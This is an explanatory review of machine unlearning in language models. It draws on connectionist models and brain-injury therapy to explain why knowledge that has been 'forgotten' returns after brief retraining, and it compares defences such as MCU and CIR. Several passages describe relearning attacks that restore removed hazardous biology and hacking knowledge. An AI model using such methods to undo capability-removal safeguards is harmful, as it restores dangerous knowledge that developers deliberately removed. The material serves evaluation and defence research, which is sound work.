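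Training a damaged network on a new task can bring it closer to its original weights before moving it away. In a simple geometric picture, the damaged network is a random point on the surface of a sphere centred on the original weights, and training moves it in a straight line towards a distant point outside the sphere. The network gets closer to its original weights at first if that line cuts through the sphere. If the distant point is ten times as far from the centre as the surface is, this happens about 53% of the time with two weights, 84% with 100 and 99.9% with 1,000.

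Harvey and Stone's network had about 2,000 weights, so 65% is well below what this geometry predicts. They attribute the gap to its simplifying assumptions, such as that training moves the weights in a straight line. They also counted only how many runs improved, not by how much. Even so, their experiment shows why a small recovery after retraining an unlearned model isn't evidence that the retraining material was related to the target.

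Stone and Jupp (2007), in *Free-Lunch Learning*, proved that if random noise disturbs the $n$ weights of a simple linear network, and the network then fully relearns $n_2$ of its associations, the average error on the others falls by a fraction $n_2/n$. Relearning 90 of 100 associations therefore removes 90% of the error on the other ten in a network with 100 weights, but only 9% in a network with 1,000.

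A few hundred reminders often have a large effect on a language model with billions of weights, although by this formula they should have almost none. One likely reason is that unlearning disturbs the weights systematically rather than at random. If it pushes every forgotten answer in the same direction, such as towards a refusal or towards RMU's single random point, the errors of different facts will have the same sign. At 60°, with errors of equal size, the benefit to an untrained fact then rises from 1/4 to 1/2. The damage would also lie in a few shared directions instead of billions of separate ones, so a few reminders could undo most of it.

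Stone and Jupp (2008) proved in *Falling towards Forgetfulness* that relearning some associations makes a linear network worse at the others, rather than better, if the damage shrinks its weights towards zero instead of making them drift at random.

### Recovery and generalisation

Items that were not retrained can also improve because retraining on the others gives the network information about them. Learning that robins and sparrows lay eggs would help a network with canaries even if it had never been trained on canaries. Atkins and Murre (1998), in *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models*, call this generalisation, and reserve "recovery" for improvement that depends on the original learning. In their networks with hidden units, recovery occurred without any generalisation. Recovery was also greater when the weights moved further back towards their old values.

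The same distinction matters for unlearned models. Researchers can measure generalisation by giving a retain-only model the same retraining, as the J-Access study did. They can also test the unlearned model on a fact it could not work out, such as an invented author's name.

Evidence from healthy people is mixed. Stone and Jupp describe an experiment in which people learned the positions of letters on an unfamiliar keyboard, partly forgot them, and relearned some. They also recovered the positions they had not relearned. But *What happens when we relearn part of what we previously knew?* (Atkins, 2001) describes a study that broadly supported the opposite prediction, that relearning some items impairs memory for the rest. This prediction comes from models that store each item separately. Human memory may therefore not always behave like networks in which relearning some items restores the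 others.

### Therapy and the site of the damage

Speech therapists are interested in the same effect because they cannot retrain a patient on every word. *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks* (Plaut, 1992) discusses E.E., a 40-year-old postal worker who had trouble getting from written words to their meanings after a fall damaged the left side of his brain. Coltheart and Byng gave him cards that each showed a written word with a picture to remind him of its meaning, such as a tree drawn on the word "bough". He practised 12 of 24 words ending in "-ough" in one study, and half of 54 common words he had misread in another.

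Plaut compared E.E. with a network that had learned the meanings of 40 short written words. One part of the network produced a rough meaning from the spelling, and a clean-up part refined it. Plaut cut connections either near the spelling input or in the clean-up part, removing enough that the network got only about 20% of the words right. He then retrained it on half the words.

| | Practised words, before and after | Unpractised words, before and after |
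|---|---|---|
| E.E., words ending in "-ough" | 4 and 12 of 12 | 1 and 7 of 12 |
| E.E., common words | 44% and 100% | 44% and 85% |
| Network, damage to the clean-up part | 20% and over 90% | 20% and 68% |
| Network, damage near the spelling | 20% and over 90% | 20% and slightly less |

E.E.'s scores were stable before the therapy and again after it, so time alone does not explain his improvement. The "-ough" words share a spelling, which might have helped the benefit spread, but Coltheart and Byng had divided the common words at random.

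According to Plaut, the two kinds of damage differ because words with similar meanings need similar clean-up, so a weight change that helps with "cat" will tend to help with "dog". In the connections near the spelling input, similar spellings such as "cat" and "cot" lead to unrelated meanings, so the changes that different words need have little in common. The benefit of retraining spread to other words only when the damaged connections did a similar job for many words.

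In a second simulation, with invented words, Plaut found that practice on unusual members of a category helped unpractised members more than practice on typical ones did. Practice on typical members made the network worse at unusual ones it had not practised. He suggests that the average of many outliers lies near the centre of a category, whereas the average of typical members is still far from the outliers. Retraining an unlearned model only on typical examples of the target might therefore give too low an estimate of how much could return.

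Other patients improved less widely than E.E. One man, J.B. (not J.B.R.), practised reading pairs of words that sound alike. He improved at reading other such pairs but not at writing any of them. C.C.M., who had trouble with spelling, practised writing similar pairs and did not improve on unpractised pairs, but did improve at writing irregular words. Plaut suggests that such differences depend on where the damage is, but he did not test this on the patients.

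We cannot tell from these cases how often therapy spreads after a stroke, and they concern reading and spelling, not a loss of knowledge about animals. Semantic dementia would be a useful contrast because it progressively destroys tissue, so one would expect practice to help with the practised words and little else. *Rehabilitation of brain damage* (1999) similarly proposes that, after a brain injury, circuits tend to recover by themselves if they lost a few connections, but lose their function permanently if they lost many.

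### A test for lost knowledge

These results suggest a test for unlearning. An evaluator divides the forgotten facts into two groups, neither of which can be inferred from the other, then retrains the model on one group and tests it on the other. If the model recovers the facts it was not retrained on, it must still have contained information about them; otherwise, the knowledge was probably gone.

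If facts that were not retrained return after a little relearning, that is stronger evidence that the model still contained them than a failure to return is that they were gone. Suppose that such facts return in 80% of models that still contain them and, because of lucky guesses, appear to return in 5% of models that don't. If a model was equally likely beforehand to contain the facts or not, a return makes it 94% likely that they were still there, while a failure to return makes it only 83% likely that they were gone.

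In Plaut's network, damage near the spelling input left the clean-up connections intact, but practice on some words did not help with the others. A clinician would probably call this an access deficit, yet the relearning test would suggest that the knowledge was gone. Weights that have shrunk towards zero could produce the same misleading result. A model too badly damaged to answer any question could too, so the evaluator also needs to test general ability.

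### Similar wording or a similar topic

In benign relearning, a model recovers forgotten material after training on harmless text that does not contain it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel, then reproduced it after training on general descriptions of the characters. The paper also cites work by Deeb and Roger in which training on subjects such as chemistry undid the unlearning of business questions.

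BLUR concluded that recovery depends mainly on how closely the retraining text matches the forgotten topic. Yoon and colleagues point out that BLUR's retraining sets differed in size, so some models had more training than others. When they trained on every set for the same number of steps and took the best score reached during training, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, even meaningless "lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much as text about the characters.

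They then compared wording and topic directly. They made Llama-2-7B forget ten of TOFU's invented authors and tested whether it could still give their full names when asked, for example, for the author born in a certain city on a certain date. They retrained some copies of the model on other questions about the same authors, and other copies on questions with the same wording about different authors. Similarity to the test questions, measured by the edits needed to turn one text into another, was 0.45 for the same-wording questions and 0.23 for the same-topic questions.

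Under all three unlearning methods tested, retraining on the same wording restored more names than retraining on questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of unlearning with gradient ascent, a small amount of same-wording retraining brought names back, while the questions about the same authors restored none, even though those questions contained the missing names. Partial matches did not count, and the model is very unlikely to have guessed a name like Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, so it recovered these names from memory rather than by generalising.

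Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning had suppressed the standard opening of the answers ("The full name of the author is") more than the names themselves. Retraining on other authors restored the opening, and the model then produced the names again. This resembles the access deficit of a patient who can find a word after hearing its first sound. Retraining on questions with the same wording also moved the weights in a direction closer to that of training on the forgotten names, as the geometry would predict.

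A further experiment suggests that practice on some authors' names restored other authors' names because of how the questions were worded, rather than because the model stores facts by type of property. The researchers rephrased the forgotten questions in many ways before unlearning them. After 50 steps of unlearning with these varied questions, retraining on other authors' names no longer restored the forgotten ones, even though it concerned the same type of property as before.

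Varying the form of the questions also reduced collateral damage. On TOFU's retained authors, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones was 0.41, compared with 0.10 when all the questions had the same form. This fits the earlier finding that forgetting facts about Challenger damaged the model's answers to unrelated questions with the same form.

Wording explains the filler result less well. The filler's similarity score was 0.18, close to the 0.19 for text about Harry Potter, but scores that low may mostly reflect chance letter matches. A general effect of further training, like the one Harvey and Stone found, is at least as plausible an explanation. Taking the best score from each run would also favour brief improvements.

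### Recovery and collapse

In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) compared how 12 unlearning methods change a model internally. They gave 11 of the resulting versions of Llama-3.1-8B the same small amount of retraining and measured how much accuracy returned on the WMDP questions about hazardous biology and hacking.

| Methods | Accuracy regained (percentage points) |
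|---|---|
| Three methods that had barely changed the model | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| RMU | 27.4 |
| Adaptive-RMU, a variant | 30.2 |
| NPO, SimNPO and DPO | at least 5.9 |
| Gradient ascent and two others that had damaged the whole model | 0 to 1.2 |

The model unlearned with RMU seems to have regained nearly all the accuracy it had lost. Gradient ascent had cut accuracy by 55%, to the chance level of 25%, so the original accuracy must have been about 56%. RMU had cut it by 48%, or about 27 points, and retraining restored 27.4 points.

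The first three versions in the table regained almost nothing because they had not forgotten anything. The versions in the last row also regained almost nothing, but because they had collapsed, with large internal changes even on ordinary text and lower scores on general subjects. An evaluator who looked only at the recovery column might mistake either result for successful deletion.

The retraining used a small part of the forget set, so the model may have relearned some of the answers directly, and this is not a clean test of whether recovery spreads to untrained facts. But every version received the same retraining, so the comparison between methods is still useful.

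TRIAGE also measures how sensitive a model's predictions on a text are to small changes in each weight, and how much unlearning alters that sensitivity. Versions with larger shifts in sensitivity on the forget set tended to recover more (a rank correlation of 0.65 across the 11 versions), so a large internal change is not a sign that unlearning will last.

The same measure can detect changes to neighbouring knowledge that test scores mostly miss. DPO, which trains a model to prefer other answers, changed the sensitivity by 7.6% on the forget set and by 17.8% on related texts that the model was supposed to keep. Yet accuracy fell less on related subjects such as virology (6.6%) than on the target (9.3%). Ataee and Triantafillou do not claim that the change in sensitivity predicts lost knowledge, and across the 12 methods it was almost unrelated to the gap in accuracy between target and neighbours.

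### Unlearning that resists recovery

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a better version of the test, following a design by Deeb and Roger. The researchers made Llama-3.1-8B forget a set of facts, retrained it on 80% of them, and tested it on the remaining 20%. They split the facts so that each part would reveal as little as possible about the other. One of their sets contains harmless facts, the dates of twentieth-century events.

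The dominant directions, those in which the model's internal states varied most across the forget set, carry what many of the texts have in common. Minor directions carry more of what is specific to each text. Unlearning mostly changed the dominant directions, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change but much less of the change in the minor directions.

In a simplified mathematical model, Xiao and colleagues derive the share of the change that retraining reverses in direction $k$ as roughly

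$$1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T),$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the internal states in that direction, $T$ is the number of retraining steps, and $c$ is a constant. If retraining has reversed 90% of the change in one direction, it will have reversed only about 2% in a direction with a hundredth of the variance. This fits the idea that a few reminders can restore many facts because the damage lies in directions the facts share.

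The obvious remedy is to put the damage somewhere else. Minor component unlearning (MCU) removes the dominant directions from the internal states before it calculates what to change. An earlier method, CIR, removes dominant directions from the weight updates instead. MLP Breaking, another unlearning method, pushes the output of certain layers away from its original direction. The table shows results for the historical dates.

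| Method | Untrained facts after unlearning | The same facts after retraining on others | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.4% | not tested | 65.1% |
| RMU | 33.0% | 64.3% | 56.8% |
| RMU with MCU | 30.8% | 54.9% | 52.0% |
| RMU with CIR | 30.7% | 37.4% | 57.1% |
| RMU with both | 31.7% | 33.7% | 57.2% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.0% | 51.5% | 60.8% |
| MLP Breaking with both | 25.9% | 30.9% | 63.8% |

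After ordinary RMU, retraining on some dates restored 88% of the lost accuracy on the others, so most of that knowledge had survived. When CIR and MCU were both added, the same retraining restored about 5%. Most of this resistance to relearning came from CIR, since MCU alone still allowed a large recovery. The combination with MLP Breaking may be more practical, because it preserved general ability much better than the RMU versions.

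Xiao and colleagues also tested whether it matters which directions MCU removes. On questions about hacking, retraining raised accuracy by 5.7 points when they had removed the dominant directions and by more than 17 points when they had removed others. This gap exaggerates the benefit of removing the dominant directions, because the models with other directions removed started at about 20%, and part of their gain was only a return to chance. Removing the dominant directions still helped, since accuracy after retraining was 31.6%, compared with about 37% for the other models.

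Another defence, sharpness-aware minimisation, looks for weights where small changes have little effect on what the model has forgotten. It gave inconsistent results in these tests and often reduced the model's general ability.

Resistance to retraining may not mean that the knowledge has been deleted. MCU is designed to avoid the shared directions that retraining restores most easily, so a model might pass the test because the surviving knowledge is now harder to recover by retraining. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments focus on relearning and leave other ways of recovering knowledge for future work. A measure such as J-Access would be a useful second check.

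### Models that never held the knowledge

Recovery in these simulations depends on old weights that retraining can approach again. A model that never learned the target has no such weights. One way to produce such a model is to filter the target out of the data before pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. This produces a large-scale version of the retain-only model. Retraining it on some of the missing facts should not teach it the others, except those it can infer or guess.

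Developers who filter training data must choose what to leave out before they train the model. A filter that removes every dangerous document about viruses will probably cause collateral damage by removing some ordinary virology too. If the filter is narrow, the same facts may remain in other documents, as facts about the shared professors did in DUSK.

Distillation after unlearning is a possible compromise. Developers first unlearn the target from an existing model, then train a new network from random weights to imitate that model's answers. If those answers no longer reveal the target, the new network has no obvious way to acquire it, even if the old one still holds it in its middle layers. Starting from random weights is important because a model that begins from its old weights may keep traces of the target, as Rupa and Andy's model did with its memorised secrets.

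If unlearning had left a model with errors about ordinary virology, a new network distilled from it would probably learn the same errors, and a little retraining might then fail to restore the harmless knowledge too. Developers would therefore need to repair collateral damage before distillation, while the old weights could still make that knowledge easier to restore.

Neither approach prevents a model from learning the target later from new text. A fair standard is that the model should need as much training to learn the facts as a retain-only model does. If it needs much less, some trace of the original learning has probably survived, even if the model answered none of the questions before this training.
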